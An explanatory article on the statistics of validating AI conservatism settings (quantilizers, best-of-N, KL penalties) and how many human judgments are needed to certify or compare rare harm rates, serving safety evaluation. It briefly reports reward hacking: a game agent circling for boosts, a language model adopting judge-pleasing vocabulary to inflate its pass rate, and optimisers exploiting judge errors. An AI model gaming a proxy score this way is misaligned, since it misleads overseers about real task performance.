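# How many human judgments it takes to validate a conservatism setting when harms are rare

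## What does a conservatism setting control, and why check it by hand?

A conservatism setting is a number that limits how far an AI system may depart from a trusted baseline to raise a score. The baseline is a distribution of outputs or actions that the developers already accept, such as the answers a language model gives before its last stage of training, or the actions of human demonstrators. The score is a rough proxy for what people want, and a computer can calculate it for every output.

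A system that maximises a proxy score tends to find the places where the score is wrong. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners and maximised its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a newer case with a language model, where a prompt change raised the system's pass rate with an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but its precision at identifying defects had not changed.

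Holding the system near a baseline limits this kind of failure but gives up some of the gain in score. The developers need to know a setting's harm rate, which is the probability that a single output produced under it is harmful by a stated definition. That rate has a mathematical upper bound, but how useful the bound is depends on the type of setting.

### Quantile settings and best-of-N

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A quantilizer with setting q ranks baseline outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it reproduces the baseline. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring output, so a smaller q is less conservative.

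The ceiling on harm follows from how the random pick works. Outputs outside the top fraction get probability zero, and those inside have their baseline probability divided by q so that the probabilities still add up to 1. No output therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so if the baseline harm rate is h, the harm rate under the setting is at most h/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states the result in terms of expected cost, which is at most 10 times the baseline's for the top 10% and at most 100 times for the top 1%. This version requires that costs are never negative. Carey shows that the guarantee fails for net value, where rare large benefits in the baseline can offset rare large harms.

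A similar argument applies to two quantile settings. The top 1% of outputs lies inside the top 2%, so its harmful outputs cannot have more total baseline probability than those in the top 2%. If r(q) is the harm rate at setting q, the harmful outputs in the top fraction q have baseline probability q·r(q). For a smaller q′, q′·r(q′) ≤ q·r(q), so moving from q to q′ multiplies the harm rate by at most q/q′. This bound does not require knowing the baseline's harm rate.

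Best-of-N is a simpler, common related method that draws N outputs from the baseline and returns the one with the highest score (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). The returned output can be harmful only if at least one of the N is, so the harm rate is at most N·h. Best-of-100 therefore has the same ceiling as the top 1%. If there are no ties, an output that outscores a share u of the baseline becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely, so raising N to N′ multiplies the harm rate by at most N′/N.

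### KL settings

Most training of language models uses a different kind of limit. The KL divergence measures how far the system's output distribution lies from the baseline. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the system makes it; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the system's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A KL setting is either a budget, which caps the divergence, or a penalty, which subtracts β times the divergence from the average score. Under a penalty, the best possible system gives each output a probability proportional to

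baseline probability × exp(score / β),

so a smaller β is less conservative. (Some authors write β for the reciprocal. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, do so, and there a larger β is less conservative.)

A KL budget gives no ceiling of the h/q kind, because it limits an average. The most it can guarantee about harm comes from the binary KL inequality. If the harm rate is h under the baseline and p under the system, then

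KL ≥ p·ln(p/h) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)).

Suppose that h is one in a million and the budget is 1 nat. At p = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000), or about 1.09, and the second is about −0.09, so they sum to 1. A budget of 1 nat therefore allows the harm rate to rise from one in a million to about 9.5%. Each harmful output contributes 11.5 nats, but the rest contribute almost nothing, so the average stays low. A budget of 0.1 nats allows a harm rate of about 1.2%. When scores have no ties, a quantile setting that keeps the top fraction q lies ln(1/q) nats from the baseline. Keeping the top 37% is therefore also 1 nat away, but it caps the harm rate at 2.7 in a million.

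If the scores have a limited range S, a penalty does ensure that no output becomes more than exp(S/β) times likelier. At the values of β developers use, this ceiling is often too high to be useful. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common β in reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and treats β = 1 as a strong stress test. For scores between 0 and 1, the ceiling is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 72 billion at β = 0.04.

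Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simple model to show how such an increase can happen. In the model, the baseline rarely produces a bad output, and the automatic judge mistakenly scores bad outputs above good ones by a fixed margin. Optimisation multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(margin/β), in the notation used here. With a margin of 0.5 and β = 0.04, the probability of a bad output rises from one in a million to about 21%.

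The ceiling becomes useful again if the score is a rank. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training method that scores an output by its position among baseline outputs. These scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no output becomes more than about 1/β times likelier. The paper reports that only about the top 5% of outputs gain probability at β = 0.01, and the top 1% at β = 0.001.

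| Setting | Highest harm rate, from a baseline rate h | Highest growth when the setting loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile, q to q′ | h/q | q/q′ times |
| Best-of-N, N to N′ | N·h | N′/N times |
| KL penalty, β to β′, scores with range S | h·exp(S/β) | exp(S/β′ − S/β) times |
| KL budget | from the binary inequality; 9.5% for 1 nat and h of one in a million | no fixed multiple |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is the best-known warning about KL limits, and it concerns the size of errors in the score. It proves that when scores under the baseline are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some output distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from error in the score, a system with that output distribution can be no more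 useful than the baseline. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. The two open reward models the paper examined looked light-tailed, so the theorem's warning applies more to future scores than to existing ones.

To find a limit that holds up better, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in probability more heavily. They proved that a Rényi budget keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. They also trained a small language model on scores they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed; under Rényi penalties it was much more stable.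 With a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most about 0.13% under Rényi divergence of order 2, compared with 9.5% under KL. The KL figure does not depend on heavy tails, because it concerns how often harm occurs, not how large the scores are.

### Why the bounds leave work for reviewers

All these ceilings are worst cases. The actual harm rate may lie anywhere below them, depending on whether harmful outputs score well. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a KL penalty limits how much the system changes but not the direction of the change. A tighter setting is also not always better. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training by itself had made the system exploit its score less than the baseline did, but raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

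Ceilings calculated from h are also only as reliable as the figure for h, which developers seldom have. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, calls for a baseline that can be sampled many times without ever producing a bad output, but concedes that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down. The usual substitute is a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how this can fail in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out, and an optimiser can then amplify that probability. A system and the people can both be close to the imitator in KL divergence while the system is infinitely far from the people.

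In practice, Carey's quantilizers only approximated the distribution to which the guarantee applies, because they were neural networks that learned from the top-scoring human demonstrations. On two of three tasks, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the demonstrations.

Developers often choose β for performance. *AGPO* (2026) compares β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 by accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, and settles on zero. On one of the sets, first-attempt accuracy was 77.2% with no penalty and 76.3% with β at 0.001. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also reports that performance falls as β rises. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent model developers have dropped the penalty altogether for tasks with rule-based rewards. These are reasonable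 ways to choose β for a mathematics benchmark, but they provide no evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

That evidence has to come from outputs produced under the setting in question, because baseline outputs are a poor substitute. Dandapanthula and colleagues found, in tasks on clinical notes and on flattery, that correcting a judge with labels on baseline samples did not stop its errors from being exploited. Automatic judges can mislead too. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared best-of-16 images from a base model with single images from a version trained by reinforcement learning. In human labels on 796 of the images, best-of-16 was behind by 5.5 percentage points. On the same images, the gap was about twice as large in one automatic judge's scores and absent in another's. Bhatnagar concludes that such comparisons need to be checked by hand.

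### A running example, and the terms of a test

Take a system that runs at a quantile setting of 2%, where 1 output in 2,000 is harmful (a harm rate of 0.0005). Its developers want to move to the top 1%, where scores are higher. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is harmful there (a harm rate of 0.001).

This doubling is the worst case that the q/q′ bound allows. It happens only if every harmful output in the top 2% is in the upper half of that range. If harm were unrelated to the score, the rate would stay at 0.0005, and if all the harm were in the lower half, the rate would drop to zero. Any increase smaller than a doubling would be harder for reviewers to find. They should not look for the problem in the baseline, because only 1 in 100,000 baseline outputs is both harmful and in the top 2%.

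In a spot check, people review a random sample of outputs and judge whether each one is harmful. Spot checks can be used for certification or comparison. Certification means showing that one setting's harm rate is below a stated tolerance, for instance that the top 2% setting causes harm less than once in 1,000 outputs. Comparison means showing that two settings have different harm rates, here that the top 1% is more harmful than the top 2%. A sample with no harmful outputs can be enough for certification, by a shortcut called the rule of three, but comparing these two settings takes tens of thousands of judgments in each arm (the outputs sampled under one setting).

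The significance level of a test is the risk of a false alarm that its users accept. At the usual 5%, the test would show a difference about one time in twenty even if both settings had a harm rate of 0.0005. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. With 80% power, four out of five studies would detect the difference between 0.0005 and 0.001. Small samples have very little power at these rates. If reviewers read 1,000 outputs from each arm, they have a 22% chance of finding no harmful outputs in either arm.

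Reviewers also miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer passes. Among 10,000 outputs from the top 1% setting, about 10 are harmful, and a reviewer with 80% sensitivity catches about 8 of them. At 99% specificity, the same reviewer wrongly flags about 100 of the roughly 9,990 harmless outputs.

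## What do reviewers prove when they find no harm?

Suppose reviewers read n outputs from one setting and find no harm. Assume also that they never miss a harmful output and that the outputs are independent random draws; if either assumption fails, the result proves less. If the harm rate is p, each output is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

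(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 judgments that find no harm, the developers can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3 in 1,000. Both settings in the running example have harm rates well below that, so the result does little to distinguish them.

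James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983, in a *JAMA* article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) also credit a 1981 paper by Thomas Louis. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

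The 3/n approximation is poor for very small samples. With 2 clean judgments, it gives 150%, which is impossible, while the exact bound is 78%. With 20, the figures are 15% and 13.9%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the approximation only for samples above 30. It always errs on the side of caution, because it is higher than the exact bound. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluator for false alarms, uses the exact formula. It found no false alarms in 20 components and reports an upper limit of 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set beforehand.

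For rarer harms, the two methods give almost the same sample size.

| Tolerance | Clean judgments, rule of three | Exact, 95% confidence | Exact, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 5,990 | 9,209 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for a detector of AI-written text, where the rare event is a false alert on a human-written document. It also explains that if people repeated the whole audit many times, the upper bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the audits. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that the true rate is below the bound after one particular audit.

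The developers must also choose the setting before they see the results. If they test many settings and keep one that happens to look clean, the risk of error grows with each setting tested. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, corrects for this by dividing the 5% risk of error among 315 candidate rules. For a tolerance of 5%, one rule chosen in advance would need 59 clean judgments, but the correction raises this to 171.

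### When the sample is not clean

Reviewers may find harmful outputs even when a setting meets its tolerance. The top 2% setting has a harm rate of 0.0005, half the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 2,995 of its outputs would contain about 1.5 harmful ones on average, and reviewers would have only a 22% chance of finding none. A plan that accepts a setting only if reviewers find no harm would therefore reject this one about 78% of the time.

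The developers need a bound that also works when reviewers find some harm. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published one in 1934. For x harmful outputs in n, the upper limit is the harm rate at which a sample would contain x or fewer only 5% of the time. When x is zero, this is the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the rule of three is an approximation to a special case of the Clopper-Pearson limit. When x is 1, the equation becomes

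(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05,

and for large n the answer is about 4.7/n. After two harms it is about 6.3/n. The textbook interval for a proportion, which relies on a normal approximation, is no substitute. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a 1997 article on clinical studies, points out that the common approximate methods cannot handle a count of zero.

| Harmful outputs found | Upper limit, one-sided 95% | Upper limit, two-sided 95% | Judgments needed for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 (one-sided) | Chance that the top 2% setting passes |
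|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n | 2,995 | 22% |
| up to 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n | 4,742 | 31% |
| up to 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n | 6,294 | 39% |

The chance of passing rises slowly with the number of judgments. To have a four-in-five chance, the developers would have to plan about 19,400 judgments and accept up to 12 harmful outputs. The earlier table's figure of 2,995 judgments is the minimum that can certify the tolerance, but it is a realistic plan only if the developers expect the true rate of harm to be far below that tolerance.

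Reviewers also have to choose the sample size in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 judgments, find one harmful output, and then continue to 4,742 as if that had been the plan. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of wrongly passing the setting rises from 5% to 7.6%. As Mandap and colleagues note, an audit whose stopping point depends on its results needs a sequential method, which is designed for repeated looks at the data.

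The two-sided limits are higher because they divide the 5% risk equally between the lower and upper ends. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero, and the true rate cannot be below it. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval its software labels 95% then gives 97.5% confidence. R-bloggers' *Example 10.8* plots the two-sided limit multiplied by n and shows it approaching 3.69. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, a team that copies this limit from its software would need 3,688 clean judgments instead of 2,995. Either convention is acceptable if the team states which one it uses.

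*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. When none of the sampled answers is harmful, the interval's lower limit is zero, so it cannot show that harm is possible. The paper's alternative method searches the tree of possible answers token by token, favouring branches that look harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Given the definition of harm, the true probability is certain to be at least this total.

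In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of a bomb and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at one sampling temperature, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of one. The tree search proved a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million. This shows that the model can produce a harmful answer, but it cannot certify a tolerance, which requires an upper bound. The method also does not measure how often users send such prompts.

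### How much does the answer depend on prior beliefs?

Developers usually want to know how probable it is that the harm rate is below the tolerance. They can calculate this with Bayesian statistics, but only if they start from a prior, a probability distribution for the harm rate before the review. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Winkler and colleagues interpret this prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* harmful outputs among *a* + *b*. After *n* clean judgments, *b* increases by *n* and *a* stays the same.

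A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a clean sample of n outputs, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. With this prior, the next n outputs have about a one-in-two chance of also being clean and about a one-in-eight chance of including three or more harmful ones. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) similarly point out in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that three events in a second sample of the same size would be quite possible.

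Suppose a sceptic's prior is equivalent to having seen 2 harmful outputs in 100, and an optimist's to having seen 1 in 1,000. Each person would be 95% sure that the true harm rate is no higher than the figure given for them in the table.

| Clean judgments | Uniform prior | Sceptical prior (2 in 100) | Optimistic prior (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8% | 4.3% | 0.30% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 0.27% |
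| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.43% | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.075% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.0097% |

With 10 judgments, the highest figure is about 80 times the lowest, so the result depends almost entirely on the prior. The uniform prior gives the highest figure because it puts half its probability on harm rates above 50%, which nobody would expect of a system that developers are considering releasing. With 30,000 judgments, the uniform and optimistic priors nearly agree. The sceptic's figure stays about 1.6 times as high as theirs however many more clean outputs the reviewers read, because clean outputs add only to b. To reach a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the optimist needs 1,996 clean judgments, someone with a uniform prior 2,994, and the sceptic 4,643.

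Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use what they know instead of a supposedly neutral prior. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior whose average is the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% bound falls to 0.11%.

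That prior has a = 0.042, which gives about a two-in-three probability that the risk is below one in a million before any patient takes the new agent. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the shape of the prior. Developers who use an informative prior for a harm rate should publish it with the result and show how the bound changes under a less favourable prior.

### How strong is the evidence from a clean sample?

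Another approach is to ask how much a clean sample should change the odds between two possible harm rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One of Kaur's examples uses the same two rates as the running example, 0.001 for elevated risk and 0.0005 for acceptable risk. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean sample at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the lower one:

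[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]^n.

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, reviewers have a 59% chance of finding no harm at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, where 1 would mean the result is no evidence either way. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% probability after finding no harm.

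Halving the odds takes 1,386 clean judgments, and cutting them to a tenth takes 4,602. Kaur derives the required ratio from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the ratio must fall to 0.01, which takes 9,204 clean judgments.

A limited budget therefore limits what a clean sample can show. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given budget. When a random sample is used as evidence of safety, a completely clean result reaches this ceiling, and relabelling or aggregating the same results afterwards cannot raise it. If the budget is N judgments and the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, a clean sample can halve the odds of the elevated rate only when that rate is above about 1.4/N. This threshold is about 1 in 72,000 for 100,000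 judgments and 1.4 in 1,000 for 1,000 judgments. A team with only 1,000 judgments therefore could not halve the odds in the running example, even with a clean sample.

The ceiling depends on how well the test separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which testers try to provoke harm, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would in the running example. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of system, its failure would not change those odds.

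Kaur also calculates the probability of "false certification", the chance that a system with a given harm rate produces a clean sample. The table includes a row for a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, calculated with the same formula.

| True harm rate | 520 judgments | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
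| 1 in 2,000 | 77.1% | 35.0% | 8.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of passing a 520-prompt test with no harm found. The probability that a system has that harm rate, given that it passed, is a different quantity because it also depends on the prior odds. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for harms that occur about once in 100 outputs but far too small for the rarest ones.

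A single harmful output can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean sample, depending on the elevated rate. With 520 judgments and the rates in the running example, one harmful output raises the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 1.54, and a clean sample lowers them by a factor of 1.3. Kaur finds that the two are equally strong when the elevated rate is about 0.69/n, or about 1.3 in 1,000 for 520 judgments, again assuming the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. When the elevated rate is lower than this, one harmful output is the stronger evidence.

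If the choice is between harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, finding one harmful output is evidence for the higher rate only in samples of fewer than about 1,386. Above that size, Kaur describes the clean outputs as outweighing the single failure. When the rates being compared are higher, this happens in smaller samples. If the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, reviewers should expect about five harmful outputs in 520 at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Finding just one favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8, and finding none favours it by a factor of 13.7.

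This applies to evidence about rates. If the question is whether a system can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproducible example nearly proves that it can, but finding none in a sample of any realistic size is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Why two clean samples do not show equal safety

Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 outputs from the top 2% setting and 1,000 from the top 1%, and find no harm in either. It would be natural to report that the change of setting made no difference, but the result does not support that. If the two harm rates are p₁ and p₂, the probability of two clean samples of size n is

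(1 − p₁)^n × (1 − p₂)^n, or about exp(−n(p₁ + p₂)).

The chance that both samples are clean depends only on the sum of the two settings' harm rates. It is the same with rates of 0.0005 and 0.001 as with 0.00075 for both, or with 0.0015 for one and zero for the other. The developers can be 95% confident that the sum is below 3 in 1,000, but they have learned nothing about how it divides between the settings. The top 1% setting could be twice as harmful as the top 2%, which is the most that the q/q′ bound allows, or not harmful at all. Kaur treats certification and comparison as separate tasks, and finds that benchmarks large enough to certify one system are often too small to compare two.

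Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, argue that the rule of three is too pessimistic for comparisons. They propose estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when a sample has no incidents, and as the observed proportion otherwise. In one example, a hospital had 2 incidents in 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.004, then changed its procedure and had none in 125. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.024 for the new risk, while their formula estimates it at 0.0032, which they take to suggest an improvement. But if the risk had stayed at 0.004, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of no incidents in 125 insertions.

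The formula may give a reasonable best guess for one procedure, but it is poor for comparing two. If reviewers find no harm in two samples of equal size, the estimates are always equal. If they read 1,000 outputs from the top 2% setting and 3,000 from the top 1% setting, and find no harm in either, the estimates are 0.0004 and 0.00013. The top 1% setting is actually more harmful, but it appears three times safer because reviewers read more of its outputs.

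Upper bounds can mislead in a comparison too. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, a supposedly cautious choice, made the disorder look less likely. The probability that the child had it was 1.8% with the bound and 5.3% with the researchers' best estimate of the rate.

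The same can happen when developers compare a new setting with an old one. If the old setting, top 2%, has a true harm rate of 0.0005 and 2,995 judgments of it find no harm, developers might record its rate as the upper bound, 0.001. The new setting, top 1%, has a true rate of 0.001, so it would look no worse than the old one.

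## How many judgments tell two settings apart?

To show that the top 1% setting is more harmful than the top 2%, reviewers must find enough harmful outputs that chance is a poor explanation for how they divide between the two. Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, a guide to software for planning clinical trials, give the usual formula for the sample size. For a one-sided test with equal arms, the number of judgments in each arm is

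n = [A·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + B·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates the developers expect under the two settings, and p̄ is their average. A depends on the significance level and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. B depends on the power and is 0.842 for 80%. The first square root measures how much the gap between two samples varies by chance if both settings have the same harm rate, and the second measures this variation if the rates differ. The denominator is the square of the true gap.

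In the running example, p₁ is 0.0005, p₂ is 0.001 and p̄ is 0.00075. Both square roots are about 0.0387, so the bracket is about 0.0963 and its square is about 0.00927. Dividing by 0.0005² gives about 37,000 judgments per arm, or 74,000 in all. That is about 25 times the 2,995 clean judgments needed to certify a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. A two-sided test, which can also detect a fall in the harm rate, needs about 47,000 per arm. These figures assume separate samples and reviewers who make no mistakes. Reviewers' errors raise the number of judgments needed, though using the same judgments for both settings can reduce it.

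| Harm rates compared | Judgments per arm, 80% power | Judgments per arm, 90% power | Harmful outputs expected in both arms together, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 | 3,680 | 5,100 | 55 |
| 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 37,000 | 51,000 | 56 |
| 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 371,000 | 514,000 | 56 |
| 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 3.7 million | 5.1 million | 56 |

When both rates fall tenfold, the chance variation in the numerator also falls about tenfold, but the squared gap falls a hundredfold. The sample therefore has to be ten times as large.

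### Counting harms instead of judgments

The number of harmful outputs hardly changes from row to row. Vaccine researchers rely on the principle behind this when they plan safety trials. RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, caused a rare and dangerous blockage of the bowel. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review, puts the risk at between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474 vaccinated infants, and notes that the trials before licensing had hinted at the problem but were too small to demonstrate it. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the makers of a later vaccine planned a trial of about 70,000 infants to look for the same harm.

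Their model starts from the total number of cases and asks how they divide between the two groups. The same reasoning works for outputs. If reviewers read n outputs from each setting, they expect n·p₁ harmful ones from the first and n·p₂ from the second. Any one of the harmful outputs therefore came from the second setting with probability

s = p₂/(p₁ + p₂) = R/(1 + R),

where R is the ratio of the two harm rates. The sample size cancels out, and so does the rarity of the harm. If the settings are equally harmful, s is 1/2, and if the second is twice as harmful, s is 2/3. Given the total, the number from the second setting follows a binomial distribution, so the problem is the same as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. The number of tosses, or harmful outputs, is

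T = [A·½ + B·√(s(1 − s))]² / (s − ½)².

For a doubling this gives 54, close to the 55 or 56 in the table. An exact binomial test needs 58 because its cutoff must be a whole number. It detects a difference if 36 or more of the 58 come from the looser setting. About 55 is a good figure for planning, whether the harm occurs once in a hundred outputs or once in a million.

| Harm rate under the looser setting | Share of harmful outputs from that setting | Harmful outputs needed in all, 80% power | Judgments per arm if the other setting's rate is 1 in 2,000 |
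|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 55% | 750 | 680,000 |
| 50% higher | 60% | 155 | 124,000 |
| Twice as high | 67% | 55 | 37,000 |
| Ten times as high | 91% | 8 | 1,500 |

Small changes of setting therefore take very many judgments to check. The last row of the table can't apply to the running example, where the q/q′ bound allows at most a doubling. A move from the top 1.2% to the top 1% can raise the rate by at most 20%, and reviewers would need about 750 harmful outputs to detect even that worst case. Developers who want a manageable number of judgments should compare settings that are far apart.

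A sample also needs at least five harmful outputs to show a difference at the one-sided 5% level, however many harmless ones it contains. If reviewers find only four, and each was equally likely to come from either setting, the chance that all four came from the looser one is 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

Developers rarely know the harm rates before the review, so it is better to plan for a number of harmful outputs than for a number of judgments. If they plan for 37,000 judgments per arm and both rates turn out to be half what they expected, reviewers will find about 28 harmful outputs instead of 55, and the power to detect a doubling will fall from 80% to about 55%. Planning to collect 55 harmful outputs avoids this loss of power, although it may take twice as many judgments.

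Meiring, Laurens and colleagues (2019), in *Typhoid Vaccine Acceleration Consortium Malawi*, planned a vaccine trial by first calculating how many typhoid cases they needed. If the vaccine prevented 80% of cases, 23 cases would give 90% power. They estimated that they needed 25,058 children to produce those 23 cases, assuming 9 cases a year per 10,000 unvaccinated children, two years of follow-up and 15% dropout. The main analysis takes place only after the planned number of cases has occurred, so the trial runs longer if typhoid is rarer than expected.

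Reviewers of AI outputs can do the same by reading equal numbers from each setting until the total reaches its target. The false-alarm rate stays at 5% because they decide when to stop based on the total, not on how it divides between the settings. But they can't know in advance how long the review will take.

### How large are existing tests?

Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used suites of safety test prompts to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. The two best-known sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, had 22.6% and 18.7%. None of the eight reached 80%, which would take about 3,679 prompts per arm. When Kaur assumed a harm rate of 8% instead, half of the suites had enough power.

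Kaur assumed these harm rates and applied them to every suite, so the suites differ in the calculation only by their number of prompts. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither counts harmful outputs. The audit shows what samples of these sizes can detect, and doesn't rank the suites by quality. At the rates in the running example, even two samples of the largest size, 2,100, would contain only about three harmful outputs in total, and an exact test would detect the doubling only about 2% of the time.

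Language model researchers have long relied on small comparisons. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. In simulations with typical variation between raters and items, this design lacked the power to detect differences smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Automatic tests also lacked power. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, a new system had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points to have an 80% chance of a significant result, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points.

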